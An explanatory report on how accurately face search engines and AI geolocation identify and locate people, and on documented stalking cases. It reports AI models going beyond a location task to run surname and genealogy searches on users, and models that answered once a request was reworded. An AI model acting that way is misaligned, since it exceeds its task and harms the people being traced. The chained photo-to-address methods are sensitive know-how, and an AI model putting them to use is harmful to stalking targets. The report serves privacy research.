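Developers submit their software to NIST, which tests it on photographs that it keeps secret. The newest results for one-to-many searches, which look for one face among many, are from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced then that its algorithm ranked first in every mugshot category, including searches of 12 million identities, and in matching border photographs against visa pictures. It said its errors on the border test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, but it did not publish the error rates.

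Those rates are probably small, judging by earlier rounds. In 2023 an Idemia algorithm found the right person 99.88% of the time in the 12-million mugshot category, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. Even single companies have improved quickly. With a gallery of 1.6 million and a false alarm rate of 1%, Rank One Computing's software missed 31% of people in 2018 and under 0.3% in 2023, according to Grother and colleagues.

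These results are good evidence that the matching step works very well with suitable photographs, but weaker evidence of how well a consumer search engine works.

Biometric Update's reports on the tests describe galleries of up to 16 million, several hundred times smaller than the one PimEyes advertises. The miss rate also counts only searches for people who have a picture in the gallery, so it doesn't measure how many people a web crawler has missed.

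NIST's test photographs also differ from those on the web. Its main categories are mugshots, visa pictures and images from border crossings and kiosks. NIST (2021) removed some images from its mugshot tests, mostly profile views, tattoos containing faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject. Every algorithm's miss rate then fell. Removing these images was reasonable for a test of mugshots, but a web crawler collects many pictures of faces on T-shirts. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) came closest of NIST's reports to testing web pictures, with 2.5 million photographs by photojournalists and amateurs.

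NIST disputes that its images are all ideal, and points to the poor webcam pictures it searches against mugshots. Grother and colleagues also show searches for one person among 12 million others. Algorithms ranked the right portrait first, with a high score, from photographs of the person wearing sunglasses, standing in shadow or turned 60 degrees from the camera, some taken more than ten years apart. For another photograph of the same person, most of the algorithms did not return the right portrait in the first 50 results. One person's pictures prove little about average accuracy, but they show that a difficult photograph can still be matched.

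NIST tests algorithms rather than the services that use them. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* lists Clearview AI among the companies that submitted new software in 2024. A consumer service may license a tested algorithm from somebody else, but it would still use its own threshold, index and collection of pictures.

### The Rapid Test of five services

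Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary web conditions in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*. They tested five commercial cloud services (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram) on pictures published within the previous year, so that the companies were less likely to have trained their software on them.

They began with two lists of names, 80 celebrities and 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics, and collected pictures for each name through Google. An image search for a name also returns spouses, rivals and strangers, so the researchers had to work out which faces belonged to the named person. They did this without labelling the pictures by hand:

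1. For each name, a service scores every pair of faces, which gives a square table of scores. If the pictures are in a suitable order, photographs of the same person form a block of high scores.
2. The researchers compute the table's eigenvectors, which pick out such blocks. In the leading eigenvector, the entries are close to 1 for faces in the largest block and close to 0 for the others.
3. They keep a name only if every service finds exactly one large block, and then decide by majority vote among the services which faces belong to it.
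4. They count how often each service fails to match two pictures of the same person, and how often it matches pictures of two people from the same demographic group.

One researcher also spent 200 hours labelling the faces by hand to check the method. The hand labels matched the method's labels for about 99.5% of the celebrity faces and 97.8% of the athletes' faces that the method kept.

Luxand and Face++ were clearly less accurate than the other three. Verigram did best on celebrities at low false match rates, and Amazon was slightly ahead on athletes. All five did worse on athletes, who were often grimacing, wearing goggles or facing away from the camera. Amazon's 2024 service was more accurate than before on the pictures the researchers had collected in 2022, so test results for a commercial service can go out of date without any announcement.

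Accuracy evidently depends on both the software a vendor chooses and the pictures. But the researchers tested one-to-one matching, in which a service compares two faces and never has to reject billions of strangers. They also kept only pictures in which every service found exactly one face, which excludes most of the background figures a face search engine could expose, such as a man walking past in someone else's holiday photo. And their automatic method set aside the harder names, dropping 57% of the athletes' correctly named faces, so it slightly underestimates the error rates.

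### Experiments on real people

Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman published the classic experiments on identifying strangers in 2014, in *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*. In one, they compared photographs of pseudonymous dating site members with public Facebook profile pictures from the same American city. They kept only the best match for each dating profile and paid online workers to judge whether the two pictures showed the same person. They identified about one member in ten.

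In one experiment, researchers photographed student volunteers on a university campus with a webcam. While each volunteer filled in a questionnaire, software searched for them among Facebook pictures connected with the university. The volunteers then looked through the candidate matches and said whether any showed them. The researchers identified about a third of the volunteers, but with fewer than a hundred taking part, chance alone could move that share by nearly ten percentage points either way. They then used the matched profiles to predict people's interests and, for some, the first five digits of their Social Security numbers.

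These figures cover the first three links of the chain from a photo to a located person together. The gallery consisted of named profiles, so every match came with a name. The software was far weaker than today's, so repeating the campus study now would probably produce a higher figure, limited mainly by how many students had a usable public picture. But Facebook has changed too, and a crawler may no longer be able to collect the same profiles.

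New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill tested PimEyes on a dozen of the paper's journalists, with their consent, for *A Face Search Engine Anyone Can Use Is Alarmingly Accurate* (2022). The service found photographs of all of them. It succeeded even when the journalist in the search photo wore sunglasses or a mask or had turned away from the camera. Some of the results were pictures the journalists had never seen.

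Twelve successes out of twelve is limited evidence of how often the search works. If the true success rate for people like these were 78%, twelve out of twelve would still happen about one time in twenty. Journalists also appear online far more than most people do, so a dozen care workers or retired bus drivers might have produced a very different result. The journalists could also recognise themselves in the results more reliably than a stranger could have.

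In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that the steps from a stranger's face to a name and personal details could be automated. Their project, I-XRAY, picked out faces in video from Meta's smart glasses and sent them to PimEyes. A language model inferred a name from the resulting pages, and people-search databases supplied details such as home addresses and phone numbers. The students filmed themselves using it on strangers, including people on public transport, and did not release the code.

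I-XRAY made almost no difference to the accuracy of the face match, because PimEyes did that part. It reduced the labour of reading through pages for clues to a name, which had been the slow part, and which a person working by hand might have given up on. A video of successful identifications does not show how many attempts failed, so it cannot be used to estimate a success rate for the general public.

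No independent laboratory appears to have published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for PimEyes, FaceCheck.ID or Lenso.ai. Such a test would need to use a random sample of consenting people, including some with no pictures online, and count the wrong faces returned as well as the right ones. Until one is done, the vendors' percentages are untested claims. Grother and colleagues use "99.5% accurate", a figure PimEyes also advertises, as their example of a claim that needs questioning. They would ask whether the figure is the share of searches that return the right person, how far down the list that person may appear, how big the database is, and what the false alarm rate is.

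### What makes a search fail

According to Grother and colleagues, a face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. They make exceptions for twins and other special cases. Most web searches that fail do so because one of these conditions is not met.

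The most important limit on accuracy is probably that the person may have no picture in the index. A better algorithm can't fix this, and a customer who doesn't know whether the person is in the index can't easily tell a true match from the closest wrong one.

Ageing reduces accuracy most for people photographed when young. Grother and colleagues searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs using pictures taken ten years later. Among people whose gallery photograph was taken in their teens, Clearview AI's software missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Someone whose only online picture is from a school sports day is therefore harder to find as an adult, at least for now, though some algorithms were much less affected by ageing than others.

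Masks, goggles, blur, odd angles and bad lighting all remove information from the face. Underexposure is a particular problem for people with dark skin, because many cameras record too little detail when less light reflects from the face. The New York Times test suggests that covering part of the face is unreliable protection. One reason is that the software has more chances to match someone who has many pictures online. If a search photo had a 30% chance of matching each of ten pictures of a person, and those chances were independent, the search would find at least one of them 97% of the time. In practice, a bad search photo tends to fail against all of the pictures together, so the real figure would be lower, but a person with many pictures online is still easier to find.

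### Who gets more false matches

False matches are more common for some demographic groups than for others. To test this, NIST used pictures from visa applications to search a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people. It compared men and women from four regions of birth (East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe), and set each algorithm's threshold so that the false alarm rate for Eastern European women was 0.2%.

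One algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times higher. Part of the larger gap arose because the gallery held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances of a false match. Dividing by that ratio leaves a gap of roughly 60 times per comparison. NIST makes a similar correction for West African women, whose false match rate was about four times that of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

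NIST finds more false matches for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young. There are exceptions, including some algorithms from Chinese developers that do well on East Asian faces. The gaps appeared even with high-quality visa pictures. NIST attributes them to training data that lacks diversity and to developers who did not train their software to equalise the rates.

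Misses differ much less between groups. In one-to-one tests of a competitive American algorithm, Grother and colleagues found that the rate of failures to match ranged from 0.16% to 0.54%, depending on country of birth. Knott and colleagues found that Amazon's and Verigram's services, the two most accurate, had higher error rates for Asian women among celebrities. They caution that this pattern may come from the pictures they collected rather than the software, because the pattern was different among athletes.

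A false match on a consumer search engine can harm both the woman being searched for and the stranger whose picture is returned. The stranger may never have used the service and has no way of knowing that her picture appeared. The two are likely to belong to the same demographic group, because in NIST's tests false matches between groups were generally at least ten times rarer than within them. So a woman whose group has a high false match rate is more likely both to get strangers in her own results and to appear in a search for someone else. NIST has not tested the consumer services this way, and the gap between groups varies so much from one algorithm to another that nobody can infer PimEyes's gap from NIST's figures.

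### Altered photographs

Some people try to defeat face search by altering their pictures with software before posting them. The software makes small changes that people barely notice but that shift the face's embedding, so that a search with an unaltered photograph no longer finds the posted picture.

Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, surveyed more than a dozen tools for interfering with face recognition. They divide face recognition into five stages where a tool can interfere: collecting pictures, preparing them, training the network, building the database of known faces, and matching a new face. Most of the tools are designed for use against an operator who runs a large system and isn't trying to find anyone in particular. Wenger and colleagues conclude that the tools will likely fail against a more targeted effort, such as hiring a private investigator.

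PimEyes fits the assumption, but a stalker who uses it may not, because they can take several new photographs in the street, which the victim has had no chance to alter, and search with each. The defence then has to work on every picture of the victim in the index, including those posted by friends, employers and race organisers, since one unaltered picture may be enough for a match. The victim also has to choose the alteration before posting, while the company can change its network later and recompute the templates for every picture it has kept.

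It is also unclear how well the alterations work. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers on hiding identity in face pictures. The papers used over 60 datasets and 20 measures, so their results are hard to compare. Testing against one recogniser is also unreliable, because a picture may defeat that one but not another. Wei and colleagues therefore measure how far an alteration moves a face's embedding on average across three recognisers, and combine this with measures of picture quality and of how much other information survives. In their example, a method called Adv-Makeup left a face looking identical to the original and scored only 0.06 out of 1 overall. The combined score doesn't show whether a search of billions of pictures would find the person, and the makers of these tools can't test directly against PimEyes's recogniser without knowing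 which one it uses.

### The whole chain, with numbers

Accurate matching is only one of the four links between a photograph and a located person. Take some invented values for a stranger in the street: a 0.6 chance that the index holds another picture of them, 0.9 that the search returns it and the user recognises it, 0.7 that the page leads to a name, and 0.5 that the name leads to a place. Then

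P(located) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.189

or about 0.19. The 0.9 is the only one of these that face recognition researchers work on, and perfecting it would raise the result only to 0.21. Raising the share of people in the index from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.28. Under these assumptions, a company that wanted to make strangers easier to find would gain more by collecting pictures than by improving its algorithm.

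The calculation leaves out people whom the search misidentifies. Suppose the user always believes the result, and that 30% of searches that don't find the right person return a lookalike instead (another invented figure). Of 1,000 searches, 540 find the right person. The other 460 are searches for 400 people who aren't in the index and 60 whom the software missed, and they return 138 lookalikes. If the lookalikes' pages lead to names and places as often as the others do, the user ends up with about 189 correct locations and 48 wrong ones, so about one in five locations would be for the wrong person.

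## How accurately a photo reveals where it was taken

A searcher who can work out where a photograph was taken may not need a face match or a name to find someone. Social media platforms may delete the GPS coordinates stored in an uploaded file, but Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) warns that widely available AI tools can locate a photograph without them. How much that helps a stalker depends on whether the software finds the right street or only the right country.

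### Three ways to place a picture

One approach divides the map into cells and trains a neural network to choose the cell a photograph came from. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives PlaNet as an example. The network assigns each cell a probability, and the estimate is a point in the most likely cell, such as its centre. Even a perfect classifier is therefore only as precise as its cells. If the cells were squares 50 km wide, choosing the right one every time would still leave an average error of about 19 km. Smaller cells would be more precise, but each needs its own training photographs, and many places have few.

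Another approach is retrieval, which uses the same nearest-neighbour search that finds faces, but with a gallery of pictures that have GPS coordinates. The software finds the stored pictures most like the new one and returns their locations. In 2008 Hays and Efros tried this with about six million photographs from Flickr. Retrieval works well when somebody has already photographed the same spot, but badly when the closest match is a different place that looks similar. For example, old streets in Paris and Lyon can look much the same, though the cities are nearly 400 km apart.

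Specialised systems of these kinds improved slowly at street level. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of geotagged photographs, a 2017 method placed 7.2% of pictures within 1 km and a 2024 method called G3 placed 16.7%, according to the comparison in *SpotAgent* (2026). Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, note that general-purpose AI models now match or exceed two of the best-known specialised systems, GeoCLIP and PIGEON. Researchers still work on retrieval, and *Pinpoint* (2026) combines it with a step that re-ranks the candidates, which cut the mean error by 118 km on a large street-view test. None of the test pictures came from within 1 km of a training picture, so the system could not succeed by memorising the street.

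General-purpose multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, use a third approach, reasoning from visible clues. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that most of the models tested seemed to describe the scene in words, turn the descriptions into search queries and refine the search until they had an answer. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a model read three shop signs in a photo of an outdoor shopping district, worked out that the shops were all in one development in Austin, Texas, and concluded that the photographer had been on an upper floor of a particular apartment building. A photo showing only a public place may therefore have led the model to someone's home.

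Shi and colleagues found that web search helped GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, place more photographs within 1 km of where they were taken, but not within 25 km. Without search, it placed 7.6% of 525 photographs within 1 km (street level) and 39.2% within 25 km (city level). With search, it placed 11.1% and 37.5%. A more structured method that the researchers designed, which also used search, reached 17.0% and 48.4%.

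### Which distance matters

Researchers measure the distance between the guessed location and the true coordinates. They usually report the median error, which is the distance that half of the guesses fall within. They also report the share of guesses within fixed distances, commonly 1, 25 and 200 km, which they label street, city and region.

The "street" label suggests more precision than a 1 km radius gives. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 square kilometres and, at 5,000 residents per square kilometre, holds about 16,000 people. Someone looking for a home still has to find the building, which is much easier if the photo shows its front. Finding a workplace may take less precision, since a searcher who knows that the person is a vet may find only one veterinary clinic in the circle. Accuracy to within 25 km may already endanger a woman who has moved away from a violent former partner,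 because he would then know which city she is in. A location accurate only to within 200 km is of little use to a stalker, except to show that someone has left the country.

Some published scores hide these differences. Many papers use a formula from the online game GeoGuessr, in which players guess the location of street pictures:

score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 500 m away earns 4,998 points and one 5 km away earns 4,983. The average error is also misleading, because a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate it. With Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, Shi and colleagues found a mean error of 521 km but a median of 9 km.

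### The 2025 and 2026 tests

Four recent tests used pictures reasonably close to what people post. The largest, in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), had Claude models and some competitors locate 6,000 Flickr photographs without search tools. Shi and colleagues collected ordinary outdoor scenes, excluding famous landmarks. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 iPhone pictures in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. Yang and colleagues chose 1,200 public photographs that raised privacy concerns, most of them because they showed people.

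| Test | Model | Median error | Close guesses | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% within 1 km | – |
| Anthropic | Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% within 1 km | – |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 9 km | 25.7% within 1 km | 58.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 29 km | 17.0% within 1 km | 48.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 km | 19.7% within 564 m | – |
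| Luo and colleagues | Untrained people | 37 km | 6.0% within 564 m | – |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | – | 28.7% within 1 km | 43.2% |

Luo and colleagues used a radius of 564 m because California's privacy law treats a location at least that precise as sensitive. A circle of that size covers almost exactly one square kilometre.

In every test, the strongest models placed between a fifth and somewhat over a quarter of the pictures within about 1 km. Their median errors vary much more between tests and depend heavily on the choice of photographs. Luo and colleagues' pictures all came from six areas of California, and untrained people recruited online had a median error of 37 km on them. The best GeoGuessr players, guessing worldwide, have a median error of 151 km. The California set was clearly easier, and the 4.6 km median for Gemini 2.5 Pro also leaves out the 15% of photographs for which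 it gave no usable answer.

Anthropic used those GeoGuessr players as its human baseline when it concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability. The comparison is loose because the players could pan and move through Street View scenes, while the models were given single Flickr photographs. Those photographs may also be easier to locate, since Flickr users may photograph recognisable places more often than a Street View car does. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that 25 models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts.

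Bellingcat tested Anthropic's conclusion with 52 previously unpublished photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, report that several models placed at least ten of them within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Ten out of 52 is 19%, with a margin of error of about eleven percentage points, which is consistent with the larger tests. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

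The same model can also score very differently in two studies. Gemini 3 Flash placed 58.5% of pictures within 25 km on Shi and colleagues' supposedly harder set, but *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports only 20.7% on Im2GPS3k. In the latter study, the model placed only 29.2% within 2,000 km, so it probably gave no usable answer for most of the pictures. A low score may therefore mean that the model failed to respond, and that a persistent user would do better.

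All of these figures are probably too high for a typical photo album. Shi and colleagues used only outdoor pictures, and Anthropic removed pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the pictures became more private, from people photographed in public, to homes with nobody in the picture, to people at home. When the only clue was a reflection in something like a car body, the models placed 3.5% of pictures within 564 m of where they were taken.

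### Small clues

Shi and colleagues examined the reasoning behind Gemini 3 Flash's successful guesses. For guesses within 1 km, the model cited signs in 69% of cases and small street fixtures in 66%. For guesses accurate only to within 200 km, it relied mostly on the type of environment, the plants and the climate. A person who wants to hide their street can therefore focus on a few details, but hiding the region would mean changing most of the picture.

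Deleting telling details from a photo isn't enough to hide where it was taken. When the researchers did this, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of the photos within 1 km of the true location, down from 17.0%, and its accuracy at 25 km barely changed. Their tool, GeoShift, instead chooses a plausible false location and replaces about three details per photo to match it. That cut the share placed within 1 km to 2.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 25.7% to 3.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker who asked for several candidate locations recovered some of the lost accuracy.

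Like software that alters faces, GeoShift does not protect pictures that friends or employers put online. It also adds invented street signs to the image, which many people would not want in their holiday photos.

### From one guess to a routine

Many people post dozens of photos, and several unreliable guesses about where they were taken can be more informative than one good guess. A single guess can only place someone on one afternoon, which doesn't amount to tracking them.

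Suppose a man lives in a metropolitan area 50 km across, and over several months he posts 20 outdoor pictures from the streets around his flat. For each picture, software has a one in five chance of guessing a location within 1 km of the flat, and otherwise guesses a random point in the metropolitan area. A searcher can't tell from one guess alone whether it is right. With 20 guesses, about four should land near the flat, all within 2 km of one another, and the chance of at least three doing so is 79%. The wrong guesses are scattered, so the chance that any three of them fall within 2 km of one another is only about 1%. A cluster of three or more is therefore a good sign of where he lives, even though most of the guesses are wrong.

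If he had posted only five pictures, the chance of three landing near the flat would be 6%. Dates make the clusters more revealing. A cluster from weekday mornings probably marks a workplace, and one from every Thursday evening might be a climbing hall, where the searcher could expect to find him next Thursday.

The example assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic about the searcher's chances. Twenty pictures of the same nondescript street may all fail for the same reason, in which case the software would easily find one person in five and fail to find the other four. Wrong guesses also tend to cluster in particular places. Anthropic found that a model that could identify only the metropolitan area would sometimes answer with the city's centre, so a cluster of guesses downtown is weaker evidence than a cluster in a suburb.

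A test on written posts gives some idea of how well models can locate real people. Anthropic asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, using an anonymised collection from 2010. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within 1 km. Of these, 95 had mentioned a specific place such as a university hall or a street, and 17 had revealed their location through slang, local teams or transit lines. The company attributed the other 23 mostly to luck. The median error was still about 20 km for the best models, so for most users a week of posts revealed little more than the metropolitan area. Nobody appears to have run the same test on several months of a real person's photographs, which would be closer to what a stalker could see.

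### GeoSpy

Companies also sell photo geolocation as a standalone product. The best-known example is GeoSpy, from Graylark Technologies in Boston. According to *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025), its founder, Daniel Heinen, built it as a side project with his twin brothers while working as an AI engineer at a defence company, then posted a link on Reddit. For months, anyone could use it. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some users asked for help stalking specific women. Heinen pushed back aggressively against these requests, but he closed public access only after the journalists contacted him.

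Graylark closed public access to its geolocation tool, GeoSpy, in January 2025. The company said it had developed the tool for government agencies and police, according to PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025), but the public version had been good enough to worry reporters. When 404 Media tested it, GeoSpy located both clear smartphone pictures and low-resolution images from a surveillance camera, according to heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*.

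GeoSpy Pro, the paid version, is mainly for law enforcement. The first confirmed buyers were the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department, which planned to use it in criminal investigations (404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*). An officer in the Los Angeles robbery and homicide division had asked for a licence for himself in October 2024, when the public could still use the free version. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that police might use the tool on evidence from a serious crime but objected to using it on large numbers of people who aren't suspected of anything.

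GeoSpy can sometimes identify the exact address where a photo was taken, even from an indoor picture with no window, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds*. That would far exceed the published results for general models, which mostly concern outdoor scenes. It is plausible for homes whose interiors appear online, for instance in property listings, because the software could match the room itself, but it would have much less to match for other homes. Cawley (2026) reported in *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* on a tool that works from household pictures, in which even the height of the towels could help identify a home.

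Closing GeoSpy to the public did not keep photo geolocation away from private users for long. In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high, available through ChatGPT, beat Google Lens and every other model tested, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Heinen considers such models a poor substitute and compared using one to "using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". But a stalker who wants to know which part of a city to search may not need that much precision. Shi and colleagues' method cost between 12 and 17 cents a picture. Other specialised products remain on sale, including GeoSeer, which Postma and Ramalho tested in 2026. One version refused four of the 52 pictures as unsuitable for geolocation.

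### Asking an assistant about a private photo

Developers of general AI assistants could have their models refuse such questions. Yang and colleagues tested whether the models withhold a location when most people would want them to. For each of the 1,200 pictures, human annotators followed written guidelines to decide whether an assistant should give the exact place, name only the city or country, or withhold the location. Under the guidelines, the default was to withhold it in cases such as children and political protests. In about three-fifths of the pictures, the person whose privacy was at stake was someone who appeared only incidentally, such as a bystander.

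The researchers then asked each model where the picture was taken, first in one simple question and then over a conversation of several turns. The table shows how often each model withheld the location, or gave something vaguer than a country, when the annotators thought it should.

| Model | One simple question | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 12% |
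| o3 | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was cautious, giving a vaguer location than the annotators wanted for 39% of all pictures and placing only 10% within 1 km. It seems difficult to withhold the location of private pictures while still identifying places like a Las Vegas casino, and no model did both well. When prompts were designed to defeat safeguards, OpenAI's o3 withheld the location 81% of the time, far more often than in ordinary conversation. Its safeguards seem to have responded more to signs of an attack than to the content of the picture, so they do little against a stalker who sounds curious.

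A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the question, and a model that won't guess a street may still name a city. When Luo and colleagues asked for an address, GPT-4o gave one for only 13% of their photographs. In Yang and colleagues' test, the same model withheld the location in only 18% of the cases where it should have. When Luo and colleagues reworded their request, GPT-4o answered for 74% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered, and Claude Opus 4 did so for 94%.

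These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Postma and Ramalho's 2026 test gives little sign of greater caution. Apart from GeoSeer's refusals, they mention only one Mistral model declining one picture for lack of information. But they had not chosen the pictures for being private.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to withhold private locations about as rarely as most of the assistants in the table did when asked one simple question. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on Yang and colleagues' pictures. The models disclosed too much in 54 to 84% of the cases where they should have withheld the location. Adding a written privacy policy to the instructions lowered this to between 41 and 57% for three models but raised it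 slightly, to 87%, for the fourth. The researchers could often predict the appropriate level of detail from a model's internal activations before it answered, even when the answer did not match it. Using this to adjust the activations as the model wrote helped all four models. But the adjustment protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to apply it.

Anthropic says it has added classifiers, programs that detect and block certain requests, against misuse of its models for surveillance and weapons development, but it gives details only about the weapons classifiers. In its test on written posts, the company blocked searches for a user's pseudonym or the exact words of a post. The models still regularly tried to identify the users, although the task was only to find where they lived. After one user mentioned a grandmother's surname in a memorial post, two models ran a surname or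 genealogy search. They found the right metropolitan area, but their guesses were about 90 km from the user's home.

None of these tests measured how often an assistant refuses to name a person from their face. Even an assistant that always refused could still help identify someone. In the I-XRAY project, the language model only had to read the pages that PimEyes had found, and an assistant has little reason to refuse to summarise web pages.

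## Documented stalking, doxxing and tracking

Tests of face search and photo geolocation measure what a stalker could do with these tools, but there is much less evidence that stalkers have used them. A few newspaper investigations describe actual searches for women, while many of the most alarming statements about PimEyes come from campaigners, politicians and prosecutors who don't cite a case.

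Cases fall into four grades, depending on what supports them:

- record, where a court or police document names the image search tool
- reporting, where a news organisation or researcher confirmed that someone used the tool on a real person
- demonstration, where people did it themselves to show that it works
- allegation, where somebody says it happens but gives nothing that others could check

The grade applies to the search, not the seriousness of the harm. None of the best-known cases of misuse by private people reaches the grade of record. Police and prosecutors have pursued men who stalked strangers they found online, but they didn't state in their published accounts whether anyone used image search.

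### Women seen online

The most detailed account of people using face search to pursue women is a 2021 Washington Post article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI. In it, security researcher Aaron DeVera described threads on the anonymous forum 4chan in which paying PimEyes subscribers offered to search for any face and post the results. Almost all the pictures showed girls and women. Some came from social media and dating profiles, and others were "creepshots", photos taken in secret. The people requesting searches often hoped for more pictures or personal details.

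One subscriber could run searches for a whole forum, so the subscription price did little to stop other members from getting searches done. If PimEyes had blocked that subscriber, it would have counted one abusive account, no matter how many people had sent in pictures.

In October 2020 a user of one such thread posted a collage titled "Complete Exposure" with a woman's name. It included pictures of her in the classroom where she taught, her driver's licence, her wedding announcement and the outside of her home, with the address. Face search may have led the poster all the way from a photo to her home, but the Post could not establish how many of the pictures came from PimEyes, or whether they all showed the same woman. The doxxing is therefore supported by reporting, while the role of face search in it is closer to an allegation. The woman declined to comment, and the Post did not report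 whether anyone came to her home. PimEyes' director, who would not give a name, replied that people can also use a car or a plate to hurt someone.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, studied ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million web images that researchers use to train image recognition software. It included pictures of women that voyeurs had taken on beaches and that had been online for years. Using reverse image search engines, Prabhu and Birhane easily linked women in such pictures to their real identities, and found teachers, medical professionals and professors among them. They published no names or numbers, to avoid drawing attention to the pictures, so their success rate is unknown. Their work shows that anyone who comes across a secretly taken picture of a stranger can try to identify her years later, even if the photographer never did.

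Demonstrations can also attract customers. In the I-XRAY project, two Harvard students identified strangers through smart glasses. Within a month of the project, PimEyes received 53 requests to connect its search to other software, compared with seven in the whole previous year, according to Biometric Update's *Republican senator targets overseas facial recognition site over ICE doxing*. Some of the requests may have come from legitimate businesses.

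Other statements about stalking are allegations. In its *Data Privacy Alert* (2024), the Cook County State's Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes in the Chicago area, says that people have used PimEyes for cyberstalking and doxxing. The office may know of such cases, but the alert describes none. Big Brother Watch, which filed a legal complaint against PimEyes in Britain, said the service enables stalking on a "previously unimaginable" scale, but its examples are of people who could use the service, such as domestic abusers.

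Two arrests in August 2026 look more like what campaigners fear, because neither man had met the woman he allegedly stalked. Police in Kent, Washington, said a 25-year-old picked a woman out on social media and then violated the protection order she had obtained. In Batavia, Illinois, officers caught a 27-year-old near a woman's house at 2:39 in the morning with burglary tools. According to *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met* (Komando, 2026), the Batavia police said he had seen his targets on social media, "researched them and found their address". The arrests are good evidence that strangers stalk women they see on social media, but they don't count as cases of image search because neither police account names an image search tool.

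### Sex workers and porn performers

FindFace was a Russian app from the Moscow company NtechLab that worked much like PimEyes. In 2016, some of its users identified sex workers and porn actresses by matching their pictures to profiles on the social network VKontakte. According to *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes*, from the watchdog POGO, FindFace users also stalked such women. This evidence is reporting, though POGO covers the campaign in one sentence and doesn't give the number of victims or mention any prosecution.

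These women were unusually exposed because they had kept two sets of pictures apart, one under a stage name and one under their own. A face search connects the two even if no page mentions both names. Someone who already knows a woman's name can also use a picture of her to search for her on porn sites. In 2019, a Chinese programmer claimed to have built a program that identified 100,000 women on adult websites, so that men could check whether their girlfriends appeared there. He reportedly shut it down after a public outcry. The evidence for the program is his own claim.

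Had the program worked as he described, it would also have accused women who had never appeared on such a site. Suppose it held one picture of each of the 100,000 women and had a false match rate of one in a million, which is an invented but fairly good figure. The chance of at least one false match in a search for an absent woman would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a million men had searched for girlfriends who weren't in the collection, about 95,000 would have got a false match. A man who was already suspicious might not have looked closely at the picture.

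PimEyes includes porn sites in its index. Its director told the Post that this helps customers find intimate pictures posted without their consent, and mentioned a performer who uses it to find sites that steal her work. These are good reasons, but customers can also use the index to look for other people's pictures. Some users have complained that searches for their own faces returned only porn actors who looked nothing like them. POGO warns that an employer or landlord could believe such a match, although it cites no case where this happened.

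### Strangers named for entertainment

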